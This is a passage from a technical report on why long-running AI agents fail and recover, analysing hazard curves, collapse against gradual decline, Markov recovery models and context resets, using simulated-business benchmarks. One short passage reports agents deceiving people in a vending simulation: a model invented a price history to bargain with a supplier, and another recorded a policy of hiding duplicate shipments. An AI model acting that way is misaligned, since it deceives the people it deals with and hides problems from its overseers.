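The duplicate check in Serval's ledger is the best evidence that the hazard rises even without earlier mistakes. The hazard of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 afterwards. Among steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, there were 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 afterwards. A second machine gave similar results. The rise is large, but it is based on five late errors on each machine.

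The task also gets harder, because by step 300 the model has to compare each new code with many more earlier ones, and some duplicates repeat a code from 300 steps before. The model was no more likely late in the run than early on to miss a duplicate when the original was only 5 or 40 steps back. Most of the late errors were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. Step number, text length and the number of codes all grow together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The hazard was much lower for larger models. After step 173, it was 0.013 per step for Qwen3-8B and 0.0005 for Qwen3-32B.

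In ordinary logs, the number of steps can also be a result of failure. Wang and colleagues note that repeated errors can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An analyst who finds that long runs fail more often may have reversed cause and effect.

### Mittal's three kinds of context

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives failure. The study covers nine models and 10,664 runs of synthetic tasks. In three of its four task families, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations: one per turn with the full history, over the same number of turns with a shortened history ("compressed"), and all in a single prompt ("padded").

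Each time the number of operations doubled, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with the single prompt. The difference between the full history and the single prompt was not significant. Mittal ruled out context length as the cause of the decline because shortening the context made the decline steeper.

That conclusion does not follow, because the compressed version also removed the agent's earlier work. An agent that has lost information it needs will do worse even if shorter text is easier to handle. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their running-total task, where keeping only the most recent turns improved accuracy. In that task, the model needs only the latest total from its earlier answers.

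*T1* (2026) describes a training fault that made agents lose text they needed. Almost every attempt to summarize the history failed, and agents kept only a short fragment of it. They repeated work they had already done, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Mittal's "geometric law", under which every step carries the same risk, also rests on inconsistent numbers. The paper gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and uses it to project 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100. But a reliability of 0.61 at every step would give about 2% success at 8 steps (0.61⁸) and effectively zero at 100. The projections may be averages of separate curves for each model and task. In that case, the 24% comes from a few combinations with almost perfect reliability, and the 0.61 average doesn't describe the individual curves well.

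The decline of 0.44 per doubling corresponds to a log-logistic curve with β of about 0.63, on which the hazard falls as tasks get longer rather than staying constant. Pooling strong and weak models could produce such a curve. The fall in accuracy during long runs is weak evidence of a rising hazard because the accuracy figures appear to include steps after the first error.

Success does drop sharply in the fourth task family, in which agents follow a hidden chain by calling a tool. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16, whereas a constant hazard would give 75% with 16. Judging by the published rates, each setting probably had about 15 runs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The drop could come from the extra steps, the extra text or earlier mistakes. Eight of the nine models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

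### Does success fall faster than a constant hazard predicts?

Khanal and colleagues claim that the risk of failure rises during a run, based on 23,392 runs of ten open models. They assume that their "long" tasks are four times the length of their "short" ones. If the hazard were constant, the long-task success rate would then be the fourth power of the short-task rate. For Qwen3 30B that would be 33%, but the model achieved only 22%. The same calculation across all ten models does not show the same pattern.

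| Model | Short tasks | Predicted for long tasks | Observed on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
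| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models did better than predicted. GLM-4.5 Air fell short by less than its margin of error. The shortfall for Qwen3 30B is also uncertain, because its true success rate on short tasks could be between 67% and 84%, which puts the prediction between 20% and 51%. The average success rate on long tasks was 50.5%. Raising the average short-task rate to the fourth power gives a prediction of 34%, while averaging the ten separate predictions, which is the better method, gives 46%.

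The assumed ratio of four is also doubtful. Short tasks take people up to 5 minutes and long ones take at least 30, so long tasks take people at least six times as long. At a ratio of six, the prediction for Qwen3 30B drops to 19%, which is below its actual result.

The other example is Mistral Nemo, which succeeded on 12% of medium tasks, whereas a constant hazard predicted 29%. That prediction assumes that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones. If they are four times as long, the prediction is 8%. The data therefore do not show that success generally declines faster than geometrically, although individual models may decline that way on some tasks.

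### Which causes have direct support

In experiments, accuracy fell when researchers added text or introduced earlier mistakes. The evidence on mistakes is more relevant to agents because it includes the ALFWorld test as well as simple arithmetic. The evidence on length comes mainly from single questions and weaker models, although Zhao's experiments with longer lists support the same conclusion. No experiment has yet shown that the number of steps raises the hazard when the context is short and correct.

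The size of both effects in current agents is unknown. Du and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues and Serval all tested models from 2025 or earlier. Self-conditioning disappeared in the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, so it may be weaker in today's models, most of which reason before they act.

The design of *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) could test the effect of steps. Models track a changing state over 100 turns of constant difficulty, and in a control condition a program-checked summary replaces the history. If accuracy still falls late in the control condition, neither long text nor earlier mistakes can be the reason.

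The summary removes both the text and the mistakes, so separating their effects requires a third condition, in which the agent would see a history of the original length with every mistake corrected. Comparing the original history with the corrected one would measure the effect of the mistakes, and comparing the corrected history with the summary would measure the effect of the extra text.

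## Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Some agents get slowly worse over a run, while others work well until something goes wrong and then stop doing anything useful. The difference matters to an operator because slow decline leaves time to step in. Published charts often hide the difference because most show an average over several runs.

### How an average hides collapses

Suppose five agents each sell 10 items a day until they break down, on days 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and sell nothing afterwards.

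| Day | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D | Run E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No agent here declined gradually, but the average column would look the same if every agent's sales had fallen by 0.1 a day. If every run works at level a until it collapses and produces nothing afterward, the average at age t is a × S(t), which is the survival curve multiplied by a.

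Plotting each run separately solves the problem. If a paper gives only averages and standard deviations, a large standard deviation can be a sign of collapses, but it doesn't prove them, because agents that decline at different speeds also spread out. In this example, the standard deviation on day 40 is 4.9, whereas it would be zero if all five agents had declined identically.

Averaging only the runs that are still selling has the opposite effect. That average stays at 10 until the last agent breaks down, so the chart doesn't show the earlier breakdowns.

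### Falling activity in Vending-Bench

Such averages are hard to interpret. In the original Vending-Bench, daily tool use fell for every model, most clearly after about day 120, which looks like gradual disengagement. But Backlund and Petersson attribute much of the fall in their two best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, to the shrinking number of runs still going.

The message limit supports this explanation. Each run was capped at 2,000 messages, so only runs that averaged fewer than 17 a day could get past day 120. The late part of the chart therefore comes from slower runs, so average activity would fall even if no agent changed its pace.

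Backlund and Petersson also plotted the five runs of each of these two models separately. Net worth grew in four of o3-mini's runs and three of Sonnet's. Sonnet kept to the same daily routine throughout its best run, whereas o3-mini spent long stretches only waiting for the next day. Its net worth dropped at around day 150, so some of the decline was real.

Many of the breakdowns began suddenly, when the agent made the same mistake as in the shortest Sonnet run. It tried to restock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived, and strayed from the task instead of waiting a few hours. Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that its supplier had cheated it and sent daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

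Agents rarely recovered from these episodes. In one exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

### Degradation models and shock models

Statisticians use different models for the two patterns. In a degradation model, a quality score drifts downwards with random ups and downs, and the run fails when the score first reaches a threshold. The simplest version is a random walk with drift:

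X(t) = x₀ − μt + σW(t)

Here x₀ is the starting score, μ is the average loss per day and σ is the size of the noise. W(t) is the sum of many tiny independent random steps, with mean 0 and variance t. If the score starts a distance d above the threshold, the mean time to failure is d/μ. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls slowly towards μ²/(2σ²).

Suppose the score starts at 100, the threshold is 60, the average loss is 1 point a day and σ is 4. Runs then last 40 days on average.

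| Day | Runs surviving | Hazard per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 81% | 0.030 |
| 40 | 38% | 0.041 |
| 80 | 7% | 0.041 |
| 160 | 0.3% | 0.038 |

The hazard is low at first because few runs can lose 40 points in a few days. It levels off later because the runs still going are mostly those that have, by chance, stayed away from the threshold.

In a shock model, damaging events arrive during the run, and any of them may end it at once. If they arrive at a constant rate of ν per day and each is fatal with probability p, the hazard is constant at νp. Suppose a vending agent places an order every five days, and one order in 20 leads to a delivery mistake from which it never recovers. Its hazard is 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01 per day, and its sales may look normal the day before it collapses. The hazard would rise with age if the agent ordered more often over time, or if each shock it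 survived left it weaker.

Degradation gives a nearly flat hazard after day 40 in the table, and shocks that do lasting damage can give a rising one, so an analyst cannot tell from the shape of the hazard which model is right. That requires a measure of quality recorded throughout each run.

### How much warning an operator gets

In the degradation example, an alarm at a score of 80 gives 20 days' notice on average. Noise makes the length of notice unreliable, and about 8% of runs reach the failure threshold within five days of the alarm.

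An alarm based on past quality cannot warn of a shock. Monitoring can only shorten the time between the collapse and the response, so the operator has to limit the damage in advance. A spending cap would do this, and an automatic stock check before the agent acts on a delivery date could prevent the mistake that ruined many vending runs.

Change-point detection looks for the moment when a series of measurements shifts to a new level. One common method, the cumulative sum, adds up shortfalls from the normal level. If normal sales are 10 a day and x_t is the number sold on day t, the running total could be

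C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + 10 − x_t − 2)

with an alarm when C_t reaches 8. Subtracting 2 each day keeps small dips from building up. If sales drop to zero, the alarm sounds on the first day, and if they drop to 6, it sounds on the fourth. If they slip by 0.1 a day, it sounds on day 33, when the agent is still selling 6.7 items a day. A lower alarm level would catch the decline sooner but cause more false alarms. The normal level also has to follow the seasons, or a quiet January will look like a failing agent.

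Khanal and colleagues detect meltdowns by a similar jump in how varied an agent's tool calls are. They found meltdowns in up to 19% of runs by the strongest models they tested, a higher rate than for weaker models, and attribute this to the stronger models' more ambitious strategies. But these models also succeeded most often, so the measure may misclassify varied, healthy work as a meltdown.

### Simulated businesses in 2026

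Andon Labs reports that the best current models show no sign of degradation in *Vending-Bench 2* and use tools at a consistent rate throughout the simulation. This version of the vending-machine simulation replaces the message limit with a full simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. GPT-6 Astra leads the leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, from a starting balance of $500.

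These figures are again averages, but they rule out an early collapse in any run by the ten leading models. Each average has a margin, such as ±$1,074 for Astra. If the margin is a standard error, the worst of five runs can be at most four times the margin below the average. If it is a standard deviation, the limit is tighter. Every Astra run must therefore have ended above $11,200, and every run by the other nine models above $2,100. A run could still have earned its money early and then stopped earning. The new version also has better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the models.

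Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports average final balances between $9,235 and $14,428 for three newer models, over six runs each. It describes misconduct by these models rather than collapse. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 invented a price history to bargain with a supplier, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Neither would show up as a decline in the bank balance. Weaker models can still lose almost everything. Grok 4.3, for example, had an average final balance of $35.

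Strong models still fail in harder simulations. *CEO-Bench* gave 16 models three attempts each at running a software company for 500 simulated days, and 25 of the 48 runs went bankrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The published averages, maximums and standard deviations of survival time are enough to estimate when each bankruptcy happened.

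| Days | Runs at start of block | Bankruptcies | Hazard in the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 48 | 4 | 8% |
| 101–200 | 44 | 11 | 25% |
| 201–300 | 33 | 5 | 15% |
| 301–400 | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| 401–500 | 25 | 2 | 8% |

The hazard rises and then falls, as in the degradation model, with cash in place of the quality score. The hazard is low at first because a company that starts with $1 million usually takes a while to spend it. Differences between models probably explain much of the later fall, because the four models that went bankrupt in every run account for 11 of the first 15 bankruptcies.

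A falling measure does not always mean the agent is failing. In their best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran out of customers well before the end but finished with $2.4 million and $11.3 million. Winding a company down can make sense when the simulation has a known end date, but it would be a failure in an ongoing role.

E-Commerce Bench, the year-long simulation of online stores, includes both quick and slow bankruptcies. Fan and colleagues report that two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt on day 17, before the agent had received any revenue. One Qwen3.5-Plus run filled four stores with stock in January, sold too little of it and failed in May, so an operator would have had months to notice the problem.

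Even agents that stayed in business often got worse at parts of the job. Of the 18 models, 16 negotiated worse prices with honest suppliers in the second half of the run than in the first. For 17, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the researchers' own company, showed a day-by-day improvement in bargaining. Comparing early and late periods cannot show whether an agent declined gradually or suddenly. Asset growth slowed after the first quarter, but Fan and colleagues found no general collapse at the end of the year.

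Long periods of low activity are also common. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two scaffolds, with three runs per combination. In each run, the agent managed an online store for a simulated year and had a chance to act every 12 simulated hours. In 10 of the 16 combinations, the agent used fewer than half of these chances, on average, during its least active 30 days. Kimi K2.6 used 11% in one scaffold and GPT-5.6 Sol used 99%, while the three human participants never missed a chance.

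However, inactivity alone is a poor sign of failure. In one scaffold, Qwen3.7-Max used only 22% of its chances during its quietest period but made more money than any other agent. Its best average was still only 27% of what human participants earned.

Other benchmarks publish too little data to show when a decline began. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models three attempts each at running a startup for a simulated year. Only three models consistently finished with more than their starting capital, but final balances cannot show when the others went wrong.

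### Real businesses

Tests with real businesses have so far been too short, or their published records too thin, to distinguish gradual decline from sudden collapse. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 online businesses that three leading models invented and ran. The businesses made 12 sales together, and all of them lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each started with $1,000 on 30 November 2026 and had no human help. The largest loss was $503, so none ran out of money. Most had hardly started trading, so there was little performance that could decline.

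The longer deployments are single cases with few published figures. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines run by AI agents, with people available to restock them. The machines had more than $14,000 in sales. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a Stockholm café two weeks after an agent took over. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an AI-run shop was losing money in September.

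Slashdot also mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters talked it into giving away all its stock. The cause was external, and the operator would not have been able to predict it from steady sales beforehand.

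## Failures an agent recovers from, and repeated failures

Some failures, such as a shop's bankruptcy, are permanent, but agents correct many of their smaller ones, as they did in most of the successful coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied. Visible error signals were about equally common in the successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Timing explains part of that gap, because the failed runs typically became unrecoverable one step after the decisive error.

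Time to first failure can rank two agents in the wrong order. An agent that makes an error every 50 steps and fixes nine out of ten can outlast one that makes an error every 200 steps and never recovers.

### A model with four states

A multistate model describes how a run moves between states. Four states are enough here: working, in trouble, failed for good and finished. The last two are absorbing, so a run never leaves them. The per-step probabilities below are invented.

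| Current state | Working next | In trouble next | Failed for good | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.01 |
| In trouble | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |

A continuous-time model uses transition rates per hour instead of probabilities per step. Both versions make the Markov assumption that the next move depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there or how long it has been there. A model of this kind is called an absorbing Markov chain.

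A spell of trouble lasts 1/(0.15 + 0.05), or 5 steps, on average, and ends in recovery 75% of the time (0.15/0.20). A spell of work ends in trouble two times out of three and in completion one time out of three. If p is the chance that a working run eventually finishes, then

p = 1/3 + (2/3) × (3/4) × p

which gives p = 2/3. Without any recovery, p would be only 1/3.

An ongoing role has no finish, so suppose that the agent simply keeps working instead. Let e be the chance of an error at each working step, d the average length of a spell of trouble, and ρ the chance of recovering from it. One cycle of work and trouble takes 1/e + d steps, and a run goes through 1/(1 − ρ) cycles on average before one ends in terminal failure. The expected life is therefore

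L = (1/e + d) / (1 − ρ)

With the values above, this is 55/0.25, or 220 steps, although the first error comes after 50 steps on average. In the next table, d stays at 5 and the other two values change.

| Chance of error per step | Chance of recovery | Expected life in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 75% | 220 |
| 0.016 | 75% | 270 |
| 0.020 | 90% | 550 |
| 0.020 | 25% | 73 |
| 0.016 | 25% | 90 |
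| 0.020 | 30% | 79 |

In an illustrative case where an agent recovers from 75% of its errors, cutting the error rate by a fifth extends its life by 23%, while raising the recovery chance by a fifth, to 90%, extends it by 150%. Better recovery has the larger effect because it reduces the share of errors that end the run from 25% to 10%. Using a three-state model, also with illustrative rates, Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery.

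Improving recovery loses its advantage over reducing errors when recovery is rare. If the agent has a 25% chance of recovering from an error, a fifth fewer errors still adds 23%, but a fifth more recoveries adds only 7%. In this example, the two improvements are equally valuable when the agent recovers from about half of its errors.

The hazard of terminal failure starts at zero because a run has to hit a problem before it can fail permanently. In the 220-step example, the hazard reaches 0.0042 per step after 10 steps and levels off at about 0.0046. Late detection of failures produces the same pattern.

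### The same answer from a matrix

Models with more states are tedious to solve by hand. A standard formula does it in one operation. Let Q be the matrix of chances of moving between the states that are not absorbing, and I the identity matrix. Then

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

The entry of N in row i and column j is the expected number of steps that a run starting in state i spends in state j before absorption. It is the sum of the same entry in every power of Q, since that entry in Q^k is the probability that the run is in state j after k steps.

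For the version with a finish, the rows of Q are (0.97, 0.02) and (0.15, 0.80). The rows of I − Q are (0.03, −0.02) and (−0.15, 0.20), and its determinant is 0.006 − 0.003 = 0.003. Inverting I − Q gives N.

| Starting state | Expected steps working | Expected steps in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 66.7 | 6.7 |
| In trouble | 50 | 10 |

Multiplying the number of visits to each state by the chance of exiting from it gives the probability of each outcome. A working run finishes with probability 66.7 × 0.01, or 67%, and fails with probability 6.7 × 0.05, or 33%. A run already in trouble still has a 50% chance of finishing, which matters when an operator is deciding whether to shut it down. If runs cannot finish, the top row becomes 200 and 20, which add up to the 220 steps found above.

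### How often agents recover from their own errors

Estimates from 2026 range from almost never to about two-thirds of the time, mostly because researchers selected different errors and defined recovery differently.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recovery rates, based on 1,403 errors in ordinary logs. Agents resolved 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. On desktop tasks, the rate rose from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of these errors were easy to notice, such as typing into the wrong field. An error still unresolved when the log ended counted as unrecovered, although the agent might have fixed it with more time.

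Resolving only some errors helped little. Agents completed the task in 60% of runs where they resolved every error, 18% where they resolved only some, and 21% where they resolved none.

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that two web agents recovered from 31% and 36% of their departures from a path recorded by a human. A departure from one person's path is not always a mistake, so these figures are only roughly comparable.

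Recovery looks much rarer when researchers start with failed runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) took 619 failed runs of computer-use agents, found the decisive error in each, and returned the agent to a point 0 to 25 steps after it. Recovery meant completing the whole task. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 23.7% of attempts, GPT-5.5 in 21.7%, and the other four models in at most 12%. These rates exclude every error that the agent corrected in the original run, so they would underestimate recovery in ordinary runs.

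Silent errors, which produce no warning, are even harder to recover from. In *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), 12 models resumed work just after such an error (for example, enabling roaming on the wrong phone line), usually in a run started by another model. A complete recovery required fixing the error and finishing the task, and in tasks with a user the agent also had to tell the user about the error. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs without help and 27% with a repair plan. For most models, being told that something was wrong, or even where the error was, made almost no difference.

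Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 of the 129 errors could not be fixed and found no fix for another 57. On fixable errors in two of the three test environments, the best model with a plan recovered 54% of the time.

Some runs in these results also do not fit neatly into one of the four states. In one environment, agents that had corrected an error with the help of a plan later undid the correction in 13 of 84 runs. In another, 40 of 84 runs that passed the final check had left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment. An operator who cares about such damage needs a separate state for runs that finish without repairing it.

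### When one recovery rate is not enough

A run's chance of recovering on the next step probably depends on how long it has been in trouble, but the four-state model gives it the same chance after 50 steps in trouble as just after an error. Duan and colleagues found a median recovery time of 2 steps in desktop tasks and 3 in web tasks, but the longest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. In the coding runs, Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

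Hu and colleagues measured the effect of delay more directly. Opus 4.8 recovered in 29% of attempts that began right after the error, 18% of those that began 20 steps later and none that began 25 steps later. The agents could see only their latest 20 screenshots, so by step 25 they could no longer see the one showing the error. Judging from the published percentages, Opus made only seven attempts at that delay, and an agent with an 18% recovery rate would fail all seven about a quarter of the time. The evidence is stronger across all six models, which made 180 attempts at that delay and never recovered. However, these attempts came only from runs that had continued for at least 25 steps after the error, and those runs may have been harder to save.

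The chance of recovery also depends on the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) assigns separate recovery rates to malformed tool calls, which the software rejects, and to well-formed calls that do the wrong thing without warning. An analyst can account for both the kind of error and how long the agent has been in trouble by splitting "in trouble" into several states, such as new and old trouble, or visible and silent trouble, but each extra state requires more data.

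### Building the states from agent logs

An analyst can also derive the states from the logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces a method for this called TraceToChain. It describes each step by features such as tool type, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state. Success and failure are the absorbing states.

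Estimating the transitions is mostly counting. If the logs contain c_i steps in state i, and c_ij of them lead to state j, the estimated chance is

Q_ij = (c_ij + 1) / (c_i + m + 2)

where m is the number of states that are not absorbing. Adding 1 to each count prevents the model from treating a move as impossible just because nobody has seen it. The adjustment is harmless in short runs but can dominate a long forecast. With five states, a state visited 1,000 times without a single failure still gets a failure chance of 1/1,007 per step. An agent that stayed in that state would have an expected life of about 1,000 steps, however reliable it really was.

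TraceToChain then checks whether the next state depends on more than the current one. It fits a second chain in which the next state depends on the last two states, and compares the two fits with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. If the second chain scores better on this criterion, the method rejects the simple chain. A separate test compares the predicted and observed times to success. The memory check is needed because the timing test rejected none of the simple chains on 15 artificial data sets with a two-step memory, whereas the memory check rejected all of them.

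For the main test, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted the chain to half of them and used it to predict the other half. The predicted and observed shares of runs that had succeeded by each step differed by at most 5.3 percentage points, with a median of 4.8 across the frameworks. The timing test also showed no significant mismatch for any framework.

The researchers used controlled, synthetic runs rather than raw benchmark runs. They generated them from absorbing Markov chains and added noise, so the results show that TraceToChain can recover such a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like one. Both held-out measures concern the timing of success, so forecasting breakdowns would need the same comparison for failure times.

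### States that the log does not reveal

When an agent's condition can't be observed directly, a hidden Markov model can infer it from the order of the agent's successes and failures. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each LLM answered a long series of benchmark questions in a single conversation, with all its earlier answers still in the context.

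The model chosen for Claude's answers to reading questions had three states, in which its success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%. The states were persistent, and once Claude entered the worst one, it stayed there for about 16 questions on average. One state was enough to model Claude's coding answers.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues conclude that treating answers as independent can make reliability estimates overconfident. This is right in principle, because a hundred failures from a few bad spells contain less information than a hundred independent ones. But their data are weak evidence that Claude had such spells, since the three-state model made the held-out answers only 24% more probable than a one-state model did.

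Their shuffling test supports the same conclusion. Putting the answers in random order removes any real memory, but the three-state model's interval for Claude's reliability was about as wide after shuffling (0.228) as before (0.218). Its extra width seems to come from fitting more states rather than from the order of the answers. They describe the work as a proof of concept and warn that sequences of benchmark questions do not represent real conversations.

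### Counting repeated failures

A run that recovers from a failure can fail again, and a curve for the first failure ignores everything after it. Recurrent-event analysis uses a counting process, N(t), the number of failures a run has had by age t. The average of N(t) over all runs is the mean cumulative function, M(t).

To estimate M(t), an analyst adds 1/n at each failure, where n is the number of runs under observation at that age. In a survival curve, a run stops counting toward n after its first failure, but here it still counts. The table shows four invented runs. Run B never fails, and run C's log ends on day 20.

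| Day | What happens | Runs under observation | M(t) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Run A fails | 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | Run A fails again | 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Run A fails again | 4 | 0.75 |
| 15 | Run C fails | 4 | 1.00 |
| 25 | Run D fails | 3 | 1.33 |

The average run has had 1.33 failures by day 25. The slope of M(t), the average number of failures per run by time t, is the failure rate, so a straight line means a constant rate and an upward bend means that failures are becoming more frequent. The mean time between failures (MTBF) summarises the same record in one number. When M(t) is used to estimate how many failures to expect from each run started, a run that has failed for good stays in n, the number of runs in the average, and adds no more failures. If it were removed, M(t) would instead estimate how many failures to expect if terminal failures never happened.

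### Failures that come in clusters

The simplest model of repeated failures is a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant rate. The variance of N(t) then equals its mean, and one failure has no effect on the timing of the next. Run A, with three failures in five days, suggests a different pattern. In a self-exciting process, each failure temporarily raises the rate:

λ(t) = μ + Σ α exp(−β(t − t_i))

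μ is the background rate, and the sum covers all earlier failures, at times t_i. Each failure adds α to the rate, and this increase fades at speed β, so each failure directly causes α/β further failures on average. If μ is 0.1 per day and α/β is 0.5, the long-run rate is 0.1/(1 − 0.5), or 0.2 per day, and half of all failures result from earlier ones.

Wang and colleagues cite an early example from SWE-agent, a coding agent that used GPT-4. Its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failure may have made the next attempt harder, or the edits that failed may have been harder to begin with. Differences between runs can also make failures seem to cause one another, because a run that is prone to failure will have many even if none causes another.

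Pan and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. Errors in one module triggered errors in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data worse than models that did not.

Clustered failures give a less precise estimate of the failure rate than the same number of independent failures. Under a Poisson process, a count of 40 failures has a standard error of about 16%. If the failures always come in groups of four, those 40 failures are only ten independent events, and the standard error is 32%. One remedy is to resample whole runs, with all their failures, when calculating a confidence interval. Dokme and colleagues similarly resampled whole tasks.

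Duan and colleagues found that after resolving one error, agents resolved 76% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They attribute the difference partly to experience. They compared 613 pairs of errors, with both errors in a pair coming from the same run. A run with five errors, each fixed before the next began, supplies ten pairs, so a few error-prone runs could strongly influence the result. A type of error that the agent has already fixed once is also likely to be an easy one, which could explain some of the difference.

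### Self-driving cars and miles driven

California's self-driving car reports provide the kind of record that agents lack. A disengagement is a recurrent event, since the car can return to autonomous mode afterwards, and the miles driven give the exposure. Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly count from December 2017 to November 2019 as

expected disengagements = miles × exp(α + βt)

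where t is the month. The rate per mile changes by a factor of exp(β) each month, however much the company drives.

| Company | Monthly change in rate per mile | Variance relative to Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 |

A value above 1 in the last column means the counts varied more than they would if failures were independent. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each standard error by the square root of that value. The correction reduced Waymo's improvement from 1.9 standard errors from zero, close to the usual threshold for significance, to 1.3, so the data don't establish that Waymo's rate fell. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained clear, and Zoox showed no trend.

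The correction widens the intervals without explaining the extra variation, which might come from bad months, new vehicles or different routes. The same model would work for agents, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles. Pan and colleagues found no public field record of agent failures that includes either measure of exposure.

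## Restarting agents and clearing their context

An operator can reset an agent's context on a schedule during a task instead of waiting for the agent to fail. In a full reset, a new session starts from notes the old one left. In compaction, the scaffold replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary, and the same session continues. Both can remove clutter and old mistakes, but also information the agent needs.

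### When a fresh start helps

If each reset restores the run's exact starting state, the run is a renewal process. The chance of surviving n cycles of length T is then S(T)^n. Without resets, the chance of surviving the same total time is S(nT).

The table compares the two over ten days, for agents that all have a 90% chance of surviving the first day.

| Weibull shape k | Hazard | No resets | Daily resets |
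|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | 72% | 35% |
| 1 | constant | 35% | 35% |
| 1.5 | rises | 4% | 35% |

An agent that is reset daily for ten days faces the risks of its first day ten times. Resets greatly improve its chance of survival if later days are more dangerous, and make no difference if every day is equally dangerous. If the first day is the most dangerous, resets halve the chance of survival.

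For any hazard, resetting an agent at intervals of T helps it survive n cycles when S(T)^n is greater than S(nT). With two cycles, this is the doubling check, which compares S(t)^2 with S(2t). An operator who knows what share of runs were still healthy at ages t and 2t can therefore estimate whether one reset at t would have helped.

### The best interval between resets

Real resets have a cost. Let q be the chance that a reset ends the run because the new session lacks something it needs, and let c = −ln(1 − q), the cumulative hazard that one reset adds. With a Weibull curve, a cycle of length T adds (T/s)^k from the running itself. Dividing the total by T gives the average hazard per day:

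g(T) = T^(k−1)/s^k + c/T

If k is above 1, the first term grows with T and the second shrinks. The minimum is where the slope is zero:

(k − 1)T^(k−2)/s^k − c/T² = 0

Multiplying by T² gives (k − 1)(T/s)^k = c, so the best interval is

T* = s(c/(k − 1))^(1/k)

If k is 1 or less, g(T) keeps falling as T grows, so the best policy is never to reset.

Suppose an agent has k = 2 and s = 20 days, and 4% of resets fail. Then c is 0.041 and T* is 20 × √0.041, or about four days. The table shows the agent's chance of surviving a 28-day job, with no reset after the last cycle.

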